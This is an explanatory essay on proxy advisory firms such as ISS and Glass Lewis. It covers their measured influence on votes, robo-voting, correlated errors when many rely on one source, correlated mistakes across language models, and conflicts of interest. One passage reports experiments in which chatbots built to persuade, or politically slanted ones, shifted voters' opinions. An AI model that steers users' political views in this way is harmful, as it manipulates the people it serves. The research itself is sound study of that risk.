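Researchers can't use a numerical cutoff to isolate ISS's influence when a dissident shareholder runs rival candidates for the board, because proxy advisors judge each contest on its own facts. In voting records from 2017 quoted by Tsu and Wang, institutions' support in proxy contests was 73 percentage points higher when ISS was in favour and 64 points higher when Glass Lewis was. These gaps are poor evidence of influence, since both sides campaign in public and a strong case may persuade both the advisors and the investors. Brav, Jiang and Li (2017) found that mutual funds were more likely to support dissidents at companies with poor share prices or accounting results,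 and when the two big advisors recommended a dissident.

Alexander, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Interim News and the Role of Proxy Voting Advice*, used share prices instead of votes. Prices moved significantly when recommendations came out, for two possible reasons. If a company will be worth $100 a share under its present board and $110 under the dissidents, and each side has an even chance of winning, the shares should trade at about $105. If a recommendation raises the dissidents' chance to 70%, the price should rise to $107, which Alexander and colleagues call a prediction effect. If traders also take the advice as a sign that the dissidents are better than they had thought, and raise the $110 to $112, the price goes to $108.40, and the extra $1.40 is a certification effect.

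They found both effects. Traders therefore believed that the recommendation helped predict who would win. They may have expected it to change votes, or they may have thought it reflected how investors already leaned, and the price alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a small effect can matter in a proxy contest, because the result is often close. In pay votes, ISS can move far more votes without changing the outcome.

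### Differences among funds and counts of robo-voting

The 25-point effect is an average, and investors differ in how much weight they give ISS's view. *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (Iliev and Lowry, 2015) reports that over 25% of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS, while others gave its advice little weight. A CFA Institute digest of the study, published under the same title (2015), describes the more independent funds as larger, with less turnover in their holdings, and part of larger fund families. Even among these "active voters", 12% followed ISS 99% of the time.

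Large managers often vote differently from what ISS recommends on shareholder proposals. In a 2018 letter quoted by Spatt, BlackRock told the SEC that ISS had recommended voting for more than 70% of such proposals, while the four largest asset managers had supported between 14% and 33%. In preliminary 2017 figures from ICI, the fund industry's trade body, funds voted for 25.7% of social and environmental proposals, while ISS supported 56.5%. ICI was defending its members against the charge of following ISS blindly, and its averages could include many small funds that do so.

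Critics usually count investors as robo-voters if their votes nearly always match the advice. The best-known figure comes from Doyle's *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), which found that 175 asset managers, with more than $5 trillion between them, had voted with ISS at least 95% of the time. The American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed group critical of proxy advisors, published the report.

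This threshold is too low to prove much. ISS, management and nearly all investors usually agree on the roughly 95% of ballot items that are routine, so an investor could reject ISS's advice on every contested item and still match it about 95% of the time. Matching 99% of the time is much more revealing, because it means the investor departs from ISS on at most about one contested item in five.

*Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (2021) reports that a large fraction of ISS's customers outside socially responsible investing follow its recommendations mechanically on every issue. But voting records alone, even when they match the recommendations perfectly, cannot distinguish this from careful agreement. Surveys offer more direct evidence, and in one by Choi and Fisch, 20% of the public pension funds that answered said they had delegated all their voting to ISS or a similar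 firm. The Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power*, another report critical of the firms, says that robo-voting has become more common in recent years.

The counts also miss investors who automate only part of their voting, for example by following ISS when it agrees with management and reading its report when it doesn't. Many of the studies use mutual funds, whose votes have long been public. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) examines other institutional managers, including hedge funds and private wealth managers, for which voting is optional. Only 44% of them vote on say-on-pay, yet the shares they vote are worth twice as much as those voted by mutual funds. Studies of how mutual funds use ISS may therefore cover the smaller part of the institutional vote.

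### Changes before the vote

A company that expects ISS to object can change its plans in advance. It will then get a favourable recommendation and a normal vote, so a study of votes will not detect ISS's influence. The effects measured so far do not include this kind of influence.

Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015) looked for such changes around the first mandatory say-on-pay votes and found that a significant number of companies altered their executive pay beforehand in ways that matched the proxy advisors' known preferences. Dey, Starkweather and White cite the study as evidence that proxy advisors make pay plans more standardised. The timing and direction of the changes suggest that companies were trying to avoid a negative recommendation, although some may have been responding to large investors who wanted the same things. Malenko and Shen checked for early changes among companies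 just below ISS's cutoff and found no difference in pay there. The two results are compatible, because a company could not easily predict which side of the cutoff it would fall on, and companies on both sides had reason to prepare.

The vote itself can lead to further changes. Under the ISS guidelines that Malenko and Shen quote, a company whose executive pay gets less than 70% support must respond adequately, or ISS may oppose its directors the following year. A typical company with ISS's backing gets about 93%, so a 25-point drop would leave it at 68%, just under the threshold. ISS's opposition can therefore be enough to produce the weak vote that ISS then expects the board to address, much as happened to the Warner Bros. pay committee.

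Dey, Starkweather and White (2024), in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement*, used a version of the cutoff method to compare companies whose say-on-pay results fell close to the level at which ISS reviews how the board has dealt with shareholders. Companies subject to the review quickly began to engage more with their investors, and the increase lasted. The response was stronger where directors were more likely to lose ISS's support. This is good evidence that ISS's policies change what companies do, even when companies risk only another non-binding recommendation.

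Companies also change their pay practices after votes with weak support. According to Malenko and Shen, earlier research found that about 80% of British companies with more than 20% dissent removed controversial pay practices, and that over 70% of American companies with at least 30% dissent changed their pay policies. An advisory vote can therefore affect a company's decisions even when the company wins it.

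### The 2025 and 2026 voting seasons

Political pressure on the proxy advisors increased in 2025, and some large investors moved away from them. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, with more than $7 trillion in client assets, said it was cutting all ties with proxy advisory firms. Tsu and Wang report that investors rely less automatically on recommendations and that votes increasingly diverge from the advice, but they give no voting data for this.

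Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies, compared S&P 500 proposals that ISS supported with those it opposed at meetings in the first half of 2026 (*Staying Alive*, 2026). The table gives the difference in average support, in percentage points.

| Type of vote | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say-on-pay | 33 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Uncontested directors | 18.1 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.6 |
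| Governance proposals | 22 | 39 | 35 | 23 |
| Social proposals | 20 | 17 | 18 | 24 |
| Environmental proposals | 20 | 17 | – | 30 |

(ISS supported no environmental proposals in 2025.)

Teneo concludes that ISS's influence has not waned. The table shows no general collapse, but it is weak evidence about influence because the gaps also depend on which proposals ISS opposes. In 2026 ISS opposed 8.3% of pay proposals, down from 9.2%. If it stopped opposing the mildest cases, the proposals it still opposed would be the worst ones, which would get low support whatever ISS recommended. Teneo suggests that ISS may have become more cautious in close cases. The 30-point gap on environmental proposals is based on only two proposals that ISS supported, out of 34. The fall for governance proposals may partly reflect a change in the mix of proposals, since the number calling for an independent board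 chair rose from 19 to 61.

The say-on-pay gap has changed little since 2010. Malenko and Shen's raw gap for 2010 and 2011 was 24 points, and their regression estimates for 2013 and 2014 were about 28, the same as Teneo's figure for 2026. The samples differ, and ISS could have lost some influence without the gap changing if investors now agree with it more often for their own reasons. A researcher could test this by tracking the investors that have left ISS. If JPMorgan's votes drift away from ISS's recommendations after January 2026 while those of similar managers do not, the advice was probably still affecting them. The test might show little for JPMorgan, because the firm had already stopped using outside voting recommendations.

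### Experiments with AI advice

Researchers can study the influence of AI more directly by deciding at random who talks to which chatbot. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this before three national elections and reported the results in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

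The effects can be larger on single issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model designed to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by about 16 points on average.

None of these figures can be compared directly with the 25 points for ISS, which are a share of actual votes. The experiments measured attitudes on a scale, and a voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will usually still vote for the other one. The chatbots were also instructed to persuade people. In the study by Lin and colleagues, they were much less persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence, which suggests that they worked more like ISS's report than like its one-word recommendation.

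An experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, is closer to ordinary advice. In it, 299 Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city's budget, with help from a chatbot that was either neutral or politically slanted. People who used a slanted chatbot moved toward its slant, even when it went against their own party. But they had nothing at stake in the imaginary city, so they had little reason to check what the chatbot told them.

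Outside the laboratory, the cutoff method works wherever software turns a continuous score into a category. *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (Cowgill, 2018) applied it to bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of reoffending, and judges saw whether the risk was low, medium or high but were free to disagree. Defendants just above a threshold spent longer in jail before trial than almost identical defendants just below it, so the label changed what judges did. The algorithm was much simpler than a current AI system, but its label was the same kind of non-binding verdict. The same comparison would work for medical software that flags a scan once its suspicion score passes a set level.

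A chatbot's answer to a voter has no such threshold, but its wording is partly random, so two people who ask the same question may get different recommendations by chance. A developer could compare the votes of people who got different recommendations, but it normally doesn't know how they voted. ISS's influence is easier to study because companies publish vote results and many funds have to disclose how they voted.

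## When many decision-makers rely on one source

Investors who follow ISS all make its mistakes at the same time. Mistakes that many people make because they rely on the same source are called correlated errors. If eleven shareholders each study a merger on their own, a few will get it wrong, but the others will usually outvote them. If all eleven follow one recommendation and it is wrong, they all vote the wrong way. Malenko and Malenko (2019) argue in *Proxy Advisory Firms* that advice can therefore lead to worse decisions even when it is better than any single investor's research. The advisor in their model is honest and can be better informed than each of its clients, so their argument doesn't rely on bias or carelessness.

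### An example with eleven voters

Suppose eleven shareholders with equal stakes vote on a merger, and six votes decide the outcome. The merger is equally likely to be good or bad for the company. A shareholder who studies it reaches the right answer 70% of the time, and the proxy advisor does so 80% of the time. Shareholders who study the merger make mistakes independently of one another and of the advisor, while those who follow the advisor all vote the same way.

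| Followers | Majority right when the advisor is right | Majority right when the advisor is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 55.2% | 90.1% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 32.9% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 11.8% | 82.3% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

The first shareholder to follow the advisor makes the group more accurate, because the advisor's opinion is new to the group and more reliable than the research it replaces. Each further follower up to the sixth makes the group less accurate. With five followers and a mistaken advisor, all six of the other shareholders must be right for the group to decide correctly. With six followers, the advisor decides the vote alone, and the remaining five shareholders could stop their research without changing the outcome. If everyone follows, the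 group does better than it would with its own research only if the advisor is right more than 92.2% of the time, well above the individual shareholder's 70%.

Shareholders may still follow the advice because it is cheaper than doing their own research. Suppose the merger would raise or lower the value of each shareholder's stake by $1 million, so that each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to each of them. Every shareholder either does research for $50,000 or buys the advice for $5,000. Switching from research to advice saves a shareholder $45,000. It lowers the group's accuracy by at most 4 points, when the number of followers rises from four to five, and that costs the shareholder about $40,000. Buying the advice is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. But if all eleven buy it, accuracy falls by 12.2 points, and each shareholder saves $45,000 but loses about $122,000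 from the lower accuracy.

The shareholders end up worse off because each one who switches also costs the other ten money and has no reason to take that loss into account. This is the free-rider problem again, except that the shareholders now have a cheap substitute for research, and using it makes their votes alike.

The result reverses if no shareholder would have done any research without the advisor. If eleven shareholders vote by coin toss, the majority is right 50% of the time. That rises to 57% if one of them follows the advisor instead, and to 80% once six do. The same advice can therefore lower the group's accuracy by 12 percentage points or raise it by 30, depending on what the shareholders would have done without it.

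### The general model

In the model from Malenko and Malenko's 2016 working paper, an odd number of shareholders, N, own one share each. A proposal is equally likely to be good or bad. If it passes, each share gains 1 in value if the proposal is good and loses 1 if it is bad. If it is rejected, nothing changes. The advisor first sets a fee, f, for a recommendation of precision π. Each shareholder then decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to buy the recommendation, pay a cost c for private research of precision p, do both, or do neither. They all vote at once, and the majority decides. Shareholders cannot abstain, so those with no information vote at random. In practice, mutual funds abstained or failed to vote in under 1% of cases between 2003 and 2012.

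A single vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied. Without an advisor, research is therefore worth

(p − ½) × the probability of a tie among the others

If each of the others does research with probability q, the probability of a tie is

C(N−1, (N−1)/2) × [¼ − q²(p − ½)²]^((N−1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Well-informed voters tend to agree, so ties become rarer as q rises, and research becomes less valuable to each shareholder. In the cases Malenko and Malenko study, shareholders do research up to the point where its value equals its cost, and some remain uninformed.

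Now suppose a shareholder can buy the advice, and all the others either follow the advisor or vote at random. A tie is then equally likely whether the advisor is right or wrong, because the random votes are equally likely to fall either way. The advice is worth (π − ½) times the probability of a tie, and research is worth (p − ½) times the same probability. If the two cost the same, the shareholder should choose whichever is right more often. An advisor that is right 71% of the time beats research that is right 70% of the time. The number of followers doesn't affect this choice, although it largely determines how much damage a mistake by the advisor will do.

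If some of the other shareholders do research, a tie is more likely when the advisor is wrong, because the researchers then tend to vote against its followers. Rational shareholders take this into account, which limits how many of them follow the advisor. Even so, Malenko and Malenko prove that whenever the advisor displaces only part of the research, the company is worse off than with no advisor. Their result is worse than the table's, where one follower helped, because the table holds the other shareholders' research fixed, while in the model they can respond to the advisor by doing less. If the advisor displaces all the research, it improves decisions only when its recommendations are accurate enough.

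Economists call this loss of research "crowding out." It differs from herding in the usual sense, where people copy one another, because these shareholders never see each other's votes. Real investors could both do less research and copy one another, since a published recommendation also helps them guess how others will vote.

### What the advisor charges

One case in the working paper has 35 shareholders. Their own research is right 65% of the time, and the advisor is right 75% of the time. Research costs 1.5% of the amount each shareholder could gain or lose. Without an advisor, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research, and the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the advisor's fee is above 2.5%, nobody buys the advice. Between 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders buy it and some still do research. Below 1.6%, nobody does research.

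The advisor chooses the fee that earns it the most, which is rarely the best fee for the company. An advisor with mediocre information has to price its advice low enough to compete with research, and the advice then displaces research that would have produced better votes. A very well-informed advisor can charge a high fee and sell to only a few shareholders. In the model, it sells to 1/√N of them, or about six of the 35, and the others vote at random. The majority is then right only about 84% of the time, even if the advisor is never wrong.

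At these prices, the advisor improves decisions only if it is right more than 92% of the time. If all the shareholders followed it, 79% would be enough. If research cost half as much, more shareholders would do it without an advisor, and even a perfect advisor would make decisions worse.

High fees are probably the smaller problem in practice. Malenko and Malenko observe that a large fraction of institutions seem to subscribe to at least one advisor, which suggests that the price doesn't keep many away. They also find that overreliance on an imprecise advisor can occur even when the fee is very small.

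### Lower fees, competition and transparency

Institutional investors told GAO that weakening ISS's market power could reduce the cost of advice. In the model, a small fee cut improves decisions if shareholders have already stopped doing their own research, because more of them then follow the recommendation instead of voting at random. If some shareholders still do research, the cut gives them a reason to stop, and decisions get worse. The best fee for the company holding the vote is close to zero if the advisor is more accurate than the shareholders would be as a group without it. Otherwise, the best fee is so high that nobody buys the advice.

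Competition could also add a second opinion, which a model with one advisor leaves out. In the example with eleven voters, suppose five follow one advisor, five follow another that is equally good and makes independent mistakes, and one does research. The majority is then right 86.4% of the time, up from 80%. With three such advisors, followed by four, four and three voters, it is right 89.6% of the time, still below the 92.2% that shareholders reach without advisors. If six follow one advisor and five the other, the second advisor adds nothing, because the first already controls the vote.

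Rival firms may not give independent advice either. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) models advisory firms that compete on price and on how they produce their advice. In the model, the firms tailor their advice to the average investor's preference, which can move voting results away from those that fully informed investors would choose.

Disclosing an advisor's quality helps shareholders decide when to follow its advice, but can also make their votes worse. Malenko and Malenko give an example with the same 35 shareholders, in which the advisor's precision is equally likely to be 50%, which is worthless, or 70%. If shareholders don't know which, they treat the advice as 60% precise, most research continues, and decisions are almost as good as without the advisor. If they learn that the precision is 70%, they all stop doing research, and the advice isn't precise enough to make up for the lost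 research. They decide better when they learn that the advice is worthless, but this gain is smaller than the loss in the 70% case. Disclosure does help if the better kind of advice is good enough to improve the vote, or if shareholders would otherwise have done no research.

The model assumes that the advisor always passes on its honest view. Malenko and colleagues drop this assumption and find that an advisor may bias its recommendations to sell more reports.

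### How well the model fits shareholder voting

ISS's clients may well leave if its advice becomes useless to them, but the similarity between their votes and everyone else's gives them no reason to leave. Defenders of the industry often point to its customers. The governance expert Nell Minow, whom Malenko and Malenko quote, described sophisticated institutions "making a free market decision to pay for outside, objective analysis". But each customer in the model's example with eleven voters also makes a sensible purchase, so such decisions don't settle whether shared reliance on one adviser is harmful.

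Whether proxy advisors do harm therefore depends on how much research they displace, and the evidence on this is indirect. Malenko and Malenko cite a study by Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, which used downloads of company filings to measure research. Institutions that did more research were significantly less likely to vote with ISS. This fits the idea that institutions substitute advice for research, but it doesn't show that the low-research institutions would have done more without ISS. Many of the small institutions that GAO interviewed would probably have done very little anyway. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* bases a testable prediction on this difference between shareholders: advisors should harm companies whose shareholders have good reason to do research, and can help companies whose shareholders all hold very small stakes.

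Uninformed shareholders can also vote with the board instead of tossing a coin. Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner (2026), in *When Do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions*, assume that the board knows at least as much as any individual shareholder. If shareholders must decide whether to do research before seeing the recommendation, they do none and approve whatever the board proposes, so there is no research for the advice to crowd out. If they can wait, a recommendation against the board might prompt them to investigate, which would make advice and research complements. The earlier finding that shareholders often don't follow "against" recommendations is consistent with this.

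Two other assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. It gives all shareholders equal stakes, but the largest asset managers have far bigger ones and employ their own analysts. In its equilibrium, no shareholder both buys the advisor's report and does its own research, though many managers do both. The risk of crowding out is probably greatest among medium-sized funds on contested votes, because these funds could afford their own research but a subscription is much cheaper.

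### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared source can also do harm where nobody votes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two companies that each hire one person from the same pool. Each company can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The companies hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Algorithmic monoculture means that both use the algorithm.

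If both companies use the same algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, that recruiter's first choice might still be available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both companies will choose, even though they would hire better people on average if both used recruiters. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the company hiring second must do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. As with the proxy advisor, the harm disappears if the shared source is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would identify the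 two best candidates.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that this loss has a limit. With any number of companies and sources, the companies' own choices yield at least half the value of the best possible combination of sources. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". But the limit applies only if every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. It also describes the worst case, and losing nearly half the value of its hires would still be serious for a company.

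Applicants may care more about being rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers that used language models to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. Around 20% got none even when each employer used a randomly chosen language model. That 20% is not a count of unfair rejections, because some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable and all the employers had the same job description.

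Shared advice can still improve separate decisions. If eleven doctors with different patients are each right 70% of the time, and they all switch to following an AI that is right 80% of the time, one more patient in ten gets the correct diagnosis on average. The switch doesn't remove a safeguard, because the doctors never voted and so never corrected each other's mistakes that way. But the AI's mistakes may all affect patients with the same unusual condition, and a second opinion from a doctor who uses the same AI would repeat the first. The voting model applies more directly to elections, juries, committees and shareholder meetings, and only to the part of the decision that has a right answer.

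### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using several AI models could prevent monoculture if the models made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether they do on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

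Models can agree even more on specialised questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often didn't select it.

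*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because surprising events cause errors for all forecasters, including humans.

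These figures don't mean that better models do more harm. The 60% and 87% count only the questions that the models got wrong, and an accurate model gets fewer wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept about 9.8% of them. Two models that each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, will both accept 3.1%. Agreement between the second pair is more trustworthy, even though their errors are more correlated.

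### Several models as separate sources

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models really provides. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. With an average error correlation of 0.391, the standard formula gives

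9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

Adding more models of the same kind could never raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, but this panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member. On two other sets of sentences, the best member was clearly more accurate than the panel. Comparable human panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes when calculated for ten annotators. The sentences are often ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, but Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on a different task with definite answers.

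Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models all gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the independent case. If three chatbots make errors independently, are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all agree, their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time, but the user sees three matching answers in both cases. The paper also cites experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent.

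Too little disagreement may be a warning sign. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. A panel that hardly ever splits may be getting easy questions, or its members may be making the same errors.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, from rival developers. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depended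 as much on how often each model was wrong as on how similar the two models were.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A vote among models cannot produce the right answer when all of them are wrong, though the number of such problems is small and mistakes in the answer key could explain some of them. Chen also found that a varied group did better than a more uniform one when the models were of similar quality. Consulting several models is therefore better than consulting one, but a user who wants an independent check would probably gain more from a human expert or the original document.

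Chatbots make it much cheaper for shareholders to study a company's filings. In Malenko and Malenko's model, a lower cost of private research leads to more research and better votes, but the model assumes that each shareholder's research produces independent mistakes. Eleven investors who each question the same chatbot about a merger may believe their mistakes are independent, as in the first row of the table, when their situation is closer to the last row.

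### Answers tailored to each user

A chatbot can give every user a different answer, so it might seem to avoid the problem of a single recommendation. Proxy advisors already do something similar by offering clients custom policies. Malenko and Malenko leave custom policies out of their model because the shareholders in it all want the same thing. Tailoring can be an improvement for investors with different aims, because a pension fund that cares about emissions and a hedge fund that doesn't may be right to vote differently on the same proposal.

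Tailoring helps much less with factual mistakes. If a chatbot misreads a $10 million bonus in a pay contract as $1 million, its answers to different investors will all rest on the wrong number. Some investors will still vote against the pay, but fewer than if they had known the true figure. Because the answers vary, the shared mistake will also be harder to notice.

Kohli's experiments support this, although they did not test personal tailoring. Rewording the question, reversing the order of the answer options or making the models' output more random left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Kohli notes that bigger changes, such as giving each model a persona, might have more effect.

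Tailoring is more promising when it uses information that only the user has, such as what an investor learned by meeting a company's directors, or a symptom missing from a patient's medical record. Users can then get different answers for good reasons, and the mistakes in those answers should be less alike. A chatbot that merely matches the user's opinions doesn't make the user's vote any better informed.

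## Conflicts of interest in selling advice

Malenko and Malenko's model of shared errors assumes that the proxy advisor always gives its honest view. But a firm that sells advice may have reasons to slant it. The firm may sell other services to the companies it judges, or belong to an owner who wants one side to win. Even without these conflicts, it may find that slanted advice sells better. A regulator could make the firm give up its consulting arm or separate from its owner, but neither change would remove a slant that comes from selling advice.

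### Consulting for the companies on the ballot

ISS sells research and recommendations to investors, while a separate unit, ISS Corporate Solutions (ICS), sells companies help with their governance. Daskal (2021), in *ISS and Other Proxy Advisory Firms' Conflicts of Interest*, explains that ICS helps companies improve their scores in ISS's own governance ratings and develop proposals for shareholders to vote on. The ratings cover the boards, pay, shareholder rights and auditing of about 5,800 companies. ISS may therefore advise investors on a pay plan that its own consultants helped to design.

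Critics fear that ISS favours companies that pay ICS and punishes those that refuse. Companies that believe this have a reason to pay, so ISS could profit from the suspicion even if its analysts were perfectly fair. In a 2020 survey by Nasdaq and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, over half of the companies said that ICS had approached them in a year when ISS had recommended against them. The survey would be more informative if it also showed how often ICS approaches companies that ISS supports.

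Garmin's chief executive complained to the SEC in 2020 that a firm's consulting side had rated Garmin's governance poorly and would explain the rating only for a large fee. The same firm's voting analysts had supported all of Garmin's governance and pay proposals. Daskal thinks this lends weight to the claim that poor ratings are used to attract consulting clients, but accepts that ISS could cite such a mismatch as evidence that its two businesses work independently.

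ISS relies mainly on a "firewall" between the two businesses, which dates from the early 1990s. ICS has its own premises, managers and staff, and the pay of ISS's analysts does not depend directly on ICS's results. ISS doesn't name ICS clients in its reports. Each report carries a general notice that the company may be a client, and investors can ask ISS's legal and compliance department for details, including how much the company paid. ISS argues that naming clients in the reports would destroy the firewall, because its analysts would then know who they were. Daskal replies that ISS would not have this problem if regulators made it separate the two businesses.

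The law professor George Dent, whom Daskal quotes, calls the concerns "overblown and somewhat anomalous". He accepts that companies may be able to buy better recommendations than they deserve. But he argues that the value of ISS's ratings depends on how much investors respect them, and that a company that thinks ISS is punishing it can say so publicly. Rivals can also advertise their independence, as Glass Lewis did in 2018 when it told the SEC that it had no consulting business because one would create "a problematic conflict of interest".

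Daskal doubts this would win over many investors. Consulting income helps ISS keep its prices low, and an index fund that competes on fees may care more about price than about the conflict. Changing advisors also means negotiating a new contract and installing a new voting system. These are good reasons to expect a conflicted firm to keep its clients, but they don't show its advice is biased.

### ISS's advice after Glass Lewis arrived

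In *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2016), the finance scholar Tao Li looked for bias by comparing ISS's recommendations before and after Glass Lewis, a serious rival, first covered each company. If ISS had been lenient towards companies that paid ICS, a competing report would make the leniency easier to spot, and ISS should become stricter. ISS keeps its list of corporate clients private, so Li treated the thousand largest US companies as likely clients and used other companies as a comparison group.

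ISS became stricter with the large companies after Glass Lewis began its coverage. Daskal gives figures from the 2018 version of the study, which covers meetings from 2004 to 2011. ISS's support for shareholder proposals, which boards usually oppose, rose by 11.9 percentage points at large companies relative to the comparison group. Its opposition to governance proposals backed by management rose by an average of 2.7%.

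The change was greatest where ISS's analysts had the most discretion. It was weaker in ordinary director elections, where ISS publishes fairly clear rules, but it reappeared for first-time nominees and for directors of underperforming companies. Li found no change for routine or social proposals. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if ISS had been doing favours, because they would be harder to hide where its rules were public.

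ISS's corporate clients may have deserved more favorable recommendations because they had paid for good governance advice. Li replies that, in that case, new competition from Glass Lewis should not have reduced ISS's support for them more than its support for other companies. The results could also be skewed because Glass Lewis chose which companies to cover and tended to pick those where investors already disagreed with ISS. The journal abstract of *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* states that such factors do not drive the results.

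A more serious weakness is that Li didn't know which companies were ICS clients. Large companies also attract more attention from investors and the press, so ISS may have taken more care over them once investors could compare its reports with a competitor's, even if those companies weren't paying ICS. The study is therefore better evidence that competition changed ISS's advice than that consulting fees had biased it. Daskal goes too far in treating it as a sign that the firewall failed. With a list of ICS's clients, a researcher could check directly whether ISS's recommendations become more favorable to a company after it hires ICS.

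To test whether the suspected favours did damage, Li compared proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. Where a proposal with a possibly biased recommendation passed, the company performed slightly worse afterwards, while its executives' pay grew faster and included more cash. Li concludes that competition reduces the conflict of interest but may not eliminate it, partly because some investors consider ISS the legally safer choice even when they prefer a rival. He adds that the findings do not discredit ISS's overall value to financial markets.

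Individual complaints are weaker evidence. Li's *Online Appendix for "Outsourcing Corporate Governance"* cites Axcelis, a semiconductor equipment supplier. Axcelis told the SEC that ISS had opposed its share plan nine days before the 2013 annual meeting, although the board had kept the plan within a limit that met ISS's standard. A conflict of interest could explain this, but so could a mistake.

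### Owners with a stake in the vote

Glass Lewis had no consulting arm, but the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which co-owned it until 2021, was an investor that took sides in contested votes. In 2012 the plan opposed the board of Canadian Pacific Railway, and Glass Lewis then made a recommendation that favoured the plan's side. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the SEC to examine the firm.

Glass Lewis's analysts may have reached the same view on their own, though the timing looks bad. A researcher could test for influence by checking how often Glass Lewis and ISS each agreed with Ontario Teachers on all the votes where it had announced a position. If Glass Lewis's advice was influenced by its owner, it should have agreed with Ontario Teachers more often than ISS did, and the difference should have shrunk after the 2021 sale.

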